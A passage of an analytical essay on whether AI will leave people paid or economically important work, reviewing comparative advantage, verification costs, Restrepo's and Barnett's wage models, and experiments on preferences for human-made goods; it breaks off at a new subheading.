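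A system could also learn to choose the services and fit their results together, which might still seem to be the one productive job left to the user. One service might recommend which others to call, and another could draft the council's brief or predict which scheme the councillors would approve. Each of these saves the council time and leaves it with less to decide. If the council accepts all of them, it can still say no but may seldom have a reason to.

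Gwern argued in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents, because a system that stops to ask a person before every step is slower than one that carries on. Developers have moved in that direction, and METR measures agents that plan and act over many steps. Drexler could answer that an agent with a limited assignment and a deadline is still providing a service. That seems fair, and most of METR's tasks fit the description. It also means that how far an AI remains a tool depends less on its capability than on how much people hand over to it, and for how long.

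### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the standard people use when they say AI surpasses humans. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by how well it performs most "economically valuable work". Both definitions measure what gets done, and Vallor thinks applying them to people leaves out most of what is valuable about being human.

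Vallor writes that Superman is superhuman because he has everything that people have, including love, grief and doubt, and has more of it. Flying does not make him superhuman in her account, since a rocket flies too. Nobody calls cheetahs superhuman, although they outrun every sprinter. On this view, an AI that feels nothing would be something other than human, however many tasks it did well.

Vallor's point about the word "superhuman" is a good one, but the argument from generality doesn't depend on that word. Airliners took most of the passengers from ocean liners, even though an aeroplane is not a superior kind of ship. An employer who wants invoices processed will likewise compare results and prices. For the productive role, the right measure is performance at tasks people pay for, though it may be a poor measure of a human life.

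The objection has more force against the larger argument that people will have no role at all. Vallor asks whether everything a person does counts as a task. A father building a sandcastle with his daughter is not trying to build it as efficiently as possible, so a machine that built a better one would not have beaten him at anything he was trying to do. It is doubtful that AI could surpass people in "every domain" if the phrase includes afternoons like this, and if it does not, AI could do so and still leave them unchanged.

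Vallor also relies on the claim that today's AI is not conscious and is "dark inside". Some researchers are less sure, and the claim could turn out to be false of later systems. Her case for human worth need not depend on it. If an AI had feelings, we would have a reason to care about it, but building the sandcastle would be no less worthwhile.

### Narayanan on laboratories and workplaces

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that AI is as transformative as the industrial revolution but denies that any laboratory milestone will "suddenly put us all out of work". In a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026, he treated AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, where discovering how electromagnetism works was a separate stage from turning it into useful products. He studies what besides capability determines whether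 an AI system is fit for real use.

The gap between METR's tasks and the work of OpenAI's employees is what one would expect if Narayanan is right. How long such gaps last depends on what causes them. Some of the delay comes from technical work, such as connecting an AI to a company's records and finding out where it fails, and a general-purpose AI could learn to do much of that. Other delays come from law, liability and customers' reluctance, which more capable models would not remove by themselves. Even these delays may protect existing jobs less than they seem to, because a new company can avoid reorganising an accounts department by never hiring one.

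Narayanan's claim is also mainly about how sudden the change will be. A person could accept all of it and still think AI will make human labour unnecessary over thirty years. The slower pace would give people more time to prepare, which is very valuable, but it would not give them other work to move into.

Narayanan makes an explicit exception for a break with past experience, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. He takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. There was more reason for concern by November, when a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America reported, though that is still far from making researchers unnecessary.

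Narayanan expects future jobs to be radically different and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together. He advises people to develop judgement, taste and skills that complement AI. He warns that people who rush to get rich before their skills become worthless will have wasted the best time in history for learning if AI turns out to amplify human ability. He is right, but people who spend those years on complementary skills will lose out if AI then acquires those skills too, so whether his advice is good depends on how likely each outcome is.

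METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But a pair would speed up even if the AI were doing nearly all the work, as happened in the last years of centaur chess. The speed-up alone is therefore weak evidence for a lasting partnership, which would require the person to keep contributing something the AI lacks.

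### Where a human advantage might last longest

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect AI to take over any work that people can reduce to a measurement, however prestigious it is or however much training it requires. People would keep an advantage in work that draws on bodily experience of the world, in judgements that nobody has found a way to measure, and in dealing with "unknown unknowns", risks that are missing from every data set because nobody has thought of them yet.

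Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More compute and accumulated knowledge push the cost of automation down quickly. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, since it depends on human time and experience. Combining the two gives four kinds of work, with names from Catalini and colleagues:

| | People can afford to verify the result | People cannot afford to verify the result |
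|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

On this account, chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread early because users can check their output in seconds. As agents take on longer assignments, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone, where a machine produces the result almost for free but nobody can tell whether it is good. Verification then limits how much of the output is valuable. People would be needed at the start to say what they want, and at the end to check the result and take responsibility for it.

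Catalini and colleagues still call this arrangement unstable. AI also makes more things measurable by turning unstructured experience into data. Agents that can run experiments and simulate situations that have never happened may eventually cope with novelty as well as people do. Catalini and colleagues suggest that human intuition may largely be the processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress. If so, people will keep each of the three advantages only until machines catch up.

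The supply of human experts may shrink as well. Junior lawyers learn to judge contracts by drafting hundreds of routine ones, so a firm that gives this work to AI stops training the people who could check the AI in twenty years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts can earn money by recording their knowledge in a form that trains their replacements. Each firm and each expert may be acting sensibly, but together they use up the expertise needed to verify AI's work.

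These predictions come from a theoretical model and depend heavily on the assumption that verification needs people. In some fields, it already doesn't need them. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof without any human time, although someone should still check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when both miss the same errors. This is a serious problem when the two are similar language models, but much less so when the checker is a proof checker, which works in a completely different way.

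People are not always good at verification either. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, plausible sources misled physicians. A human check is worth paying for only if it catches enough errors to cover its cost, and even then a firm may skip it if someone else will bear the damage. Catalini and colleagues therefore want the law to make firms liable for what their agents do. Liability would create demand for reliable checking, and firms would hire people to do it as long as they were the most reliable checkers the firms could afford.

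## Comparative advantage and paid work

In 1817, David Ricardo explained how a country that is worse than its trading partner at making everything can still gain from trade. Even a very bad producer usually has a comparative advantage in something, so being worse than AI at every task does not by itself leave a person without work. This gives economists a reason to doubt the argument from generality, which assumed that people who lose a task to a machine need another that they can do better or more cheaply than machines.

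### A worked example

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The AI is 100 times as fast at writing reports and ten times as fast at cooking meals.

The AI needs a fiftieth of an hour to cook a meal, which is enough time for it to write two reports. The person needs a fifth of an hour, which is enough time for them to write only a fifth of a report.

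| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | One meal costs | One report costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 50 | 2 reports | ½ meal |
| **Person** | 1 | 5 | ⅕ report | 5 meals |

The person gives up fewer reports by cooking than the AI would, so the person should cook. Suppose each of them works for an hour and somebody wants five meals. If the AI cooks them in six minutes, it has time left for 90 reports, and the person writes one more. If the person cooks them, the AI can write 100 reports. Having the person cook therefore yields nine more reports and the same five meals.

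Comparative advantage determines which job a person should take, but the price of AI limits how much that job can pay. Suppose an AI can do a person's hour of cooking in six minutes, and an hour of the person's report writing in 36 seconds. Cooking is the better job for the person whatever AI costs, because it saves more of the AI's time. But nobody has a reason to pay more for that hour of cooking than for the six minutes of AI time it saves. If an hour of AI time costs $100, the person's hour is worth at most $10. If it costs $1, the person's hour is worth at most 10 cents, even though they cook as well as before.

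The experiments in which people made an AI's answers worse by overruling it do not count against this example, because the person in it works separately from the machine.

### Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to jobs in 2024. His reason is that AI depends on a limited supply of compute and people don't.

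Smith imagines an amount of compute that produces $1,000 of value when an AI doctor uses it for an hour's appointment, or $2,000 when an AI electrical engineer uses it. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI doctor produces five times as much, but using the compute for the appointment gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

This arrangement depends on compute staying expensive. Suppose the compute for an appointment costs *p* dollars. A patient who sees the AI gains 1,000 − *p* dollars, and one who sees the human doctor gains $200 minus her fee. The doctor is the better choice only if her fee is less than *p* − 800 dollars. When the compute costs $2,000, she can charge almost the full $200. At $900 she can charge no more than $100, and at $800 she can charge nothing. The cook's maximum wage fell in proportion to the price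 of AI, but the doctor's reaches zero while compute is still expensive, because a patient who sees her gives up a much better appointment.

Readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would also demand more from AI and so raise the value of its best uses. But the price of compute depends on the least valuable use still worth paying for. As companies build more data centres, they can serve the most valuable uses first and then move on to less valuable ones, so the price would fall unless demand grew as fast as supply. It is hard to say whether it would.

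Smith argued that people will keep well-paid work if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting the energy and land that data centres may use. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had missed this condition and taken him to be promising good jobs for everyone. He also worried about people's ability to adapt. If AI doctors were cheaper than human ones for ten years and then became more expensive again, medical schools would have declined in the meantime.

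### Machines that people can copy

Smith illustrates comparative advantage with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway because his time is limited. If he could copy himself, he might have a copy do the typing.

Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, raised a version of this objection with Smith by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about wealth would feed and house people when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith answered that comparative advantage requires a constraint specific to AI, and that chip production might provide one. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, so perhaps nobody can keep turning energy into compute cheaply without limit. Newman pointed out that the world could keep building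 the existing kind of factory, and Smith agreed.

Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most of the economics. Both thought there should be plenty of work for people if nature or the law limits how many AIs anyone can run. Without such a limit, many people might become destitute unless society shared out the wealth. Smith added that such destitution would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman did not expect a natural limit to hold. They still disagreed about chip manufacturing, but the theory of comparative advantage has no bearing on that question.

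Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* also raises practical objections. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. If the best job for a person changes every few months, people may not be able to retrain in time.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a small model economy to study how copying AI affects pay. The economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but help the others work together. Before AI arrives, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. Part of this pay is a scarcity premium, since firms cannot make more coders.

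Firms can then use unlimited copies of an AI about as capable as the average person in the model. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators. Once the AI surpasses every human at coding, writing and coordination, comparative advantage keeps the coders and writers employed, but the coordinators lose their jobs. Imas and colleagues say this describes the economy only around the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not consider what happens if AI improves further.

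Employment also depends on the lowest pay people will accept. In those results, anyone can get 0.25 without working. When Imas and colleagues raise this to 1 and gradually improve the AI's coordination, the number of coders and writers with jobs drops from twelve to zero almost at once, because firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed by people. The AI is then still well below the best humans at every skill. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that people can lose their work before AI surpasses them at everything.

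### The horse analogy

The economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology had increased demand for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but they created so much local carting that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Cars and tractors then replaced horses at nearly all their work, and by 1960 the American horse population was about 85% below its peak.

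Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work once machines outperformed them. Suppose a tractor ploughs five times as much as a horse and hauls ten times as much. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and using it for that frees the tractor to haul. But the farmer will keep the horse only if the extra hauling is worth more than the hay, the stable and the hours spent looking after the animal. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but machines still replaced horses. Smith thinks the important costs were urban land and human time, which were more profitable in other uses. He thinks the equivalent danger for people is that AI's owners bid up the price of energy until others cannot afford fuel or food.

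People would probably do better than horses. Engines beat horses by fairly similar factors at most of their work, so there was little to gain from dividing the work between them. AI's lead over people is much more uneven, which leaves more room for specialisation. But the AI in the worked example also had a very uneven lead, and the person's hour could still be worth as little as ten cents. If AI makes the things people produce abundant, the price of those things can fall faster than people's output rises.

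People can also use new tools. Tractors replaced horses but made farmers more productive, because farmers could drive them. AI will presumably lead to many more tools that people can use, but somebody has to pay for them. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the possibility that investors stop equipping people because equipping AI is more profitable. Workers' wages could then fall even as technology improved.

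The most important difference may be that horses owned nothing and could not vote. People own the AIs, and the owners may spend some of their new wealth on services they want from other people. But someone who owns no shares or land still has only a wage. Smith expects governments to tax AI's owners or limit AI's energy use before they let people starve. That seems likely in a democracy. But, as Newman objects, people's survival would then depend on politics, whereas comparative advantage was supposed to secure it without government intervention.

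### Barnett on land and wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it sets a lower limit on wages. Anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, but that wage may not cover food.

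Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *T*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *T* is land or any other input that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which in this formula is

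wage = *a* *Y* / *L*.

If AI can replace people in all work, deploying more AIs has the same effect as increasing labour, *L*. Suppose labour and capital both grow by a factor of λ while land and technology stay the same. Because land is fixed, output grows by a factor of less than λ, and the wage is multiplied by λ⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts the wage in half.

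Better technology can make up for this. In the example, *A* would only have to double. Barnett thinks technology may well keep making up for it for many years, even after companies have deployed AI widely, but he doubts that it can do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation eventually slows, the number of AIs can keep growing, and wages will fall.

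Wages could fall quickly before then if AIs multiply faster than the equipment they work with. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Barnett admits this version of the argument is imprecise, since AIs would also help build railways.

Wages have sunk to subsistence before, because for thousands of years populations grew faster than the productivity of farmland. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long, since people starved and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. If AI can do the same work, a shrinking human population no longer raises wages. They can fall to the cost of maintaining an AI, which may need less energy than a person and doesn't get tired.

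Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. These are his own judgements, since the formula contains no dates. They take into account that laws may protect human workers or customers may prefer them. He is more optimistic about living standards than about wages, because people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

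The formula unrealistically treats an AI as equivalent to the same number of workers in every job. When AI's lead varies between jobs, more AIs would make people more productive at some of them, which could slow the fall in wages considerably. Barnett's conclusion could still hold if AIs eventually needed less land and energy than people to do every job.

### Restrepo's model

A more detailed model comes from the economist Pascual Restrepo, whose *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) asks what happens to work in the long run if computers can do all of it. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

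*X* = *L* + *Q* / α,

where *L* is the human labour on that work, *Q* is the compute on it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. In the worked example, matching an hour of human cooking takes a tenth of an AI-hour, so α is 0.1 for cooking. For reports it is 0.01. The economy combines all the kinds of work into output, with constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

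Restrepo adds two premises:

1. For every kind of work, α eventually becomes finite and settles at some level above zero. In other words, enough compute can replace people at anything.
2. Compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit over time.

The first premise covers physical work, because Restrepo counts energy and the machines that AI controls as part of compute. It even covers therapy, because he reasons that a tireless AI that knows a patient perfectly could make up for the missing human touch if it used enough compute. But the premise is only that automation is possible, and some work may take so much compute that it makes more sense to leave it to people.

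Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot grow forever unless bottleneck work also grows forever or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

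#### Why full specialisation fails

In the slides for *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo uses an example to show why AI and people would not keep specialising in different kinds of bottleneck work as compute grows. At first, AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine. With more compute, bread becomes more plentiful while the supply of wine stays the same. Eventually another bottle is worth so much more than another loaf that it makes sense to use some compute for wine. People can go on making wine, but AI makes some too.

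In Ricardo's theory, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price. In the long run, AI is like the large country. It does every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and any work it leaves entirely to people is supplementary.

#### From multiplication to addition

Suppose for simplicity that all work is bottleneck work, so that AI does some of every kind. A unit of human labour then has the same effect as α extra units of compute. If α is a tenth, an hour of human cooking frees a tenth of an AI-hour for other work. We can therefore multiply human labour by α and add it to the stock of compute.

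People contribute most by doing whatever saves the most compute. Restrepo calls the amount saved by a unit of labour with a particular skill its compute-equivalent units, or CEU. For the person in the worked example, who can cook or write reports, this is the larger of 0.1 and 0.01. With constant returns to scale, total output becomes

*Y* = *A* (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) *H*(*s*)).

Here *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*, and Σ adds up the contributions of all the skills. *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. If people still do some supplementary work without AI, their contribution adds a separate term.

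Before AI can do everything, output may depend on the product of compute and labour, so that it falls to zero if either is missing. In the long run, their contributions are added together instead, so if everybody stopped working, output would fall only by the amount people had been contributing.

#### Wages and the labour share

In a competitive market, people earn what they add to output. The wage for skill *s* is therefore

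*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

This is the same calculation as in the worked example, where the person saved a tenth of an AI-hour and an AI-hour was worth $100 or $1. The wage stays positive because compute always has another use. People who do supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than the formula gives, because at the formula's wage, using compute instead would be worthwhile. Restrepo thinks such work could provide stable jobs, but not wages that rise with the economy.

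The labour share is the part of the economy's income that goes to workers. In this model, it is at most

Σ CEU(*s*) *H*(*s*) / (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) *H*(*s*)).

The human contribution stays the same while *Q* keeps growing, so the labour share tends to zero. If people earn 100 in total and compute earns 100, the labour share is a half. If compute's earnings then rise to 9,900, the labour share drops to 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen.

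This limit could be very far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, a total that might eventually reach a maximum of 10⁵⁴. By these estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as all of today's computers. But AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job, and the labour share would then shrink much sooner.

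Restrepo also describes two ways of getting there. If compute is the main constraint, companies automate gradually as they acquire more of it, and wages change smoothly. If AI's abilities are the main constraint, companies already have the compute and automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers may then suddenly lose a large part of their pay, especially when AI masters the last task that their skill was good for.

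### What separates Restrepo from Barnett

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce what they did before, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. A competitive economy already arranges work as productively as possible, so the move cannot increase total output. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

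Restrepo and Barnett both assume that AI can do all work and that people earn what they add to output. But Restrepo's conclusion depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Barnett also includes land, which nobody can produce more of and which people in the zone without AI would need for farms and houses.

When an AI-hour costs $1, cooking a meal costs two cents. If a meal requires only compute and labour, the person who earns ten cents an hour can buy five meals with an hour's pay, as many as they could have cooked in that hour without AI. If each meal also uses ingredients from scarce farmland, and the land costs eight cents per meal, an hour's pay buys one meal. If demand from data centres raises the land cost to 98 cents per meal, one meal takes ten hours of work.

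Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other scarce resources matter. He expects the problem to be limited, because AI should help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, combined wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land as they own their labour. This is true of people as a group, but many workers own no land, and higher rents would make them poorer.

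The two also look at different periods. Barnett's pessimism is strongest for a distant future in which technology has stopped improving, while Restrepo assumes that compute can grow without limit. They may not disagree much about the first few decades.

Benzell and Fradkin agree with Barnett on the theory, though Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the resources people need before they can set up a separate economy. Yet, assuming humanity has not destroyed itself, Benzell gives a 70% chance, and Fradkin 80%, that average real wages will be higher a century after AI can do all work than they are today. Barnett gives a two-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within a century. The theory does little to settle the forecast, since people who accept much the same version of it disagree this much.

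### The objections of Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a formal response to Restrepo's paper, questions the assumption that compute can replace people at everything. It gives athletes as a counterexample, since human struggle is part of what makes sport worth watching. But it shows that most of Restrepo's results do not need the assumption. Output can grow without limit as long as AI can do a set of tasks sufficient for growth, even if other work always needs a person.

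Their objection to constant returns to scale is more serious. Rare earth minerals and other materials could limit growth however much compute there is, which is close to Barnett's point about land. Restrepo's formula also combines the production of goods with the satisfaction people get from them, and satisfaction may not have constant returns either. As people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare and education, and they eventually have enough of some goods. They may also want fulfilling work for its own sake, in which case automating all of it would take away something they value.

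Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers would benefit. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas the real transition starts from today's economy, where computers already raise people's earnings. He does not show that moving from partial to full automation would raise wages. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive what they add to output.

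Their last objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Better algorithms have compensated for much of this. By one estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. But algorithms have limits too. If both kinds of progress slowed, automation could remain too expensive for many jobs. Compute would then stay scarce, and Smith's optimism about pay would be much better founded.

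The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital income will not dwarf labour income unless investing in more capital stays worthwhile however much already exists. A shortage of land would eventually make further investment unprofitable. Rapid progress also makes investment less worthwhile, because it makes last year's AI obsolete and so raises the cost of owning it. The land shortage that lowers wages in Barnett's argument could therefore also stop labour's share of income from falling to zero.

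### A job, an adequate wage and economic importance

Comparative advantage gives people a good chance of having something useful to do as long as AI is scarce, but that work may not be a paid job. An employer has to recruit a worker, explain the task and pay the minimum wage, and nobody will do all that for an hour of work worth ten cents. Some people would also turn the job down, particularly if they had another income.

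Whether a wage is adequate depends on what it buys. The cook on ten cents an hour might eat well or starve, depending on the price of farmland. A person with no job could live comfortably on a share of AI's profits, so low wages would be much less worrying if everyone owned some compute or received a public income from it, both of which Restrepo mentions as possibilities.

A person's economic importance is how much other people would lose if that person stopped working. Refuse collectors earn modest wages, but residents notice within days when they strike. In Restrepo's long-run economy, people could earn more than they do now but be much less important economically. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Even a general strike in that world would reduce output by only about as much as the strikers' own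 wages, a tiny part of the total.

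## Goods and services people want from other people

Restrepo's conclusion that people would not be missed assumes that enough compute can replace anyone. Work that buyers want a person to do would be an exception, because a machine cannot meet that demand however well it does the work. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. Imas expects it to grow as AI makes everything else cheap.

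### Four reasons for preferring a person

Suppose a woman buys a mug from a local potter instead of a factory-made one. She may think the potter's mug keeps tea hot for longer. She may like the fact that a person made it, or want a mug that nobody else has. She may also buy it because the potter is her brother.

If a woman buys a potter's mug only to drink hot tea, she will switch as soon as a factory makes a better one at the same price. Her other preferences can persist even when machines make better mugs. If she wants a mug made by a human, any potter can supply it, but if she wants one made by her brother, only he can, and he might have given it to her for free. A wish for something exclusive may not protect potters at all, because a factory could make one mug of each design and then delete the file. It helps potters only if buyers value exclusivity less in machine-made things.

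Surveys often fail to separate a preference for humans from doubts about the quality of AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults which tasks they would hand to an AI agent, and found them more willing to hand over travel and communication than mental or physical health. But someone who refuses an AI nurse may want a human one, or may only doubt that the AI is good enough. Respondents who trusted the AI more also wanted it to do more, which suggests that some of the reluctance was about quality and could fade as AI improves.

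### Imas's argument for a growing relational sector

Imas begins with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas thinks AI could have a similar effect on most of what the economy now produces:

1. AI will make goods and services that need no human involvement much cheaper, so people will be able to afford more.
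2. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on relational goods and services.
3. AI cannot increase the number of people available to provide them.
4. So spending and jobs will shift towards the relational sector.

The second premise is about income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is *e* and people become *g* times as rich, the share of their income that they spend on it is multiplied by

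*g*ᵉ⁻¹.

With an elasticity of 1.5, for example, people who became four times as rich would double the share of their income they spend on relational goods. The share could not keep rising this way forever, since it cannot exceed 100%.

Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. He also notes that in 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Richer people therefore buy more of certain services that currently need a lot of labour, but this doesn't show that they want the labour to be human, because until recently there was no alternative.

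Imas explains why the demand would keep growing with an idea from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things because other people want them. Imas adds that they want them even more when others can't have them. Unlike the desire for bread, the desire to have what others lack is not satisfied when everyone becomes richer.

Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that it will stay substantial. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on commodity exports might lose that income without having enough rich customers at home to replace it.

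### Bids for things that others cannot have

Imas had already tested part of this idea in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023). In the model behind these experiments, the most a person will pay for something is

*v* + α*E*.

Here *v* is how much the buyer values the thing in itself. *E* is how much more the keenest excluded person is likely to want it than the buyer does, and it is zero if nobody is excluded. α is how much the buyer enjoys having what that person cannot get.

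In the first experiment, researchers offered 118 people from a university's volunteer pool a T-shirt they had designed for the study. Participants wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by misstating what it was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some people from buying. The median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

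Exclusion also raised bids in an auction experiment with 274 people, but much less when the experimenter barred those who wanted the shirt least. A third experiment offered 446 people online a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Bids rose with the number of people who might be barred, unless the bidder knew that those people wanted the print less than the bidder did. In the last experiment, 100 people bid for the same print, and barring 40% of them at random raised the median bid from $4 to $6. Imas's essay describes this increase as nearly a doubling, but Imas and Madarász put it at about 50%.

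These experiments provide good evidence that people value exclusivity, but not that they value human work, since exclusivity would presumably also help sell a T-shirt designed and printed by machines. The evidence linking exclusivity to human work comes from a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints with different descriptions of AI's part in making them. According to Imas, being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. He suggests that people see anything an AI has made as reproducible, however few copies exist.

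Imas does not give the number of participants, and his accounts of the result differ. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that whether there was one copy or 500 made "no difference" for AI art. The essay's figures do show a difference for AI art, but they imply a fairly small advantage for human artists. If both kinds of print sold for $10 each in large numbers, the only copy would be worth $14.40 if a person had made it and $12.10 if an AI had. Exclusivity would give the human artist a price advantage of about 19%, which may not cover the extra cost of human labour.

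### A market for computer games

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether buyers favour human work. In a market for simple computer games, people working with AI competed against AI working alone. The market involved 1,025 Americans in three studies between July and September 2026.

In the first study, 296 members of the public each designed three games. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. They could play each version before asking for more changes. Then, as customers, they said how much they would pay, up to $1, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. The designer received that amount.

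For the AI-designed games, a language model replaced the human designer. It wrote one paragraph of ideas, from the same prompt each time, and the same coding agent carried them out. The model could not play the game or revise it. In the second study, 180 people with creative jobs designed games. In the third, 549 new customers judged games from both groups and from the AI.

#### Whether people have better taste

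Customers in the first study would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. Games designed by professionals also fetched less than the AI's. Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those of either group. These results are evidence against a common view among people who expect human work to survive, which is that AI will do the routine parts while humans supply the taste.

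The AI may have won partly by having more ideas. Its instructions to the coding agent averaged 235 words, compared with 89 in total for a professional and 60 for an amateur. People made better games after watching the AI design one, but customers still preferred the AI's games. The best human games did not beat the best AI games either, though one might expect hundreds of different designers to produce a few outstanding games.

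Only 51 of the professionals worked in the games industry. Most of the others were graphic designers or made online content, so the result is weaker evidence about expert game designers. The professionals also had only minutes and three rounds of changes, although the AI had just one attempt.

#### Whether people expect to have better taste

Before seeing the AI's work, amateurs predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing the game. If workers elsewhere are equally overconfident, many will start retraining late.

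Most of the designers had enjoyed the job, and more than four in five were at least moderately proud of their game. Watching the AI design a game slightly reduced their pride. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that national income statistics would not record the loss of such work, because they count wages and products but not the satisfaction of making something.

#### Whether buyers prefer human work in itself

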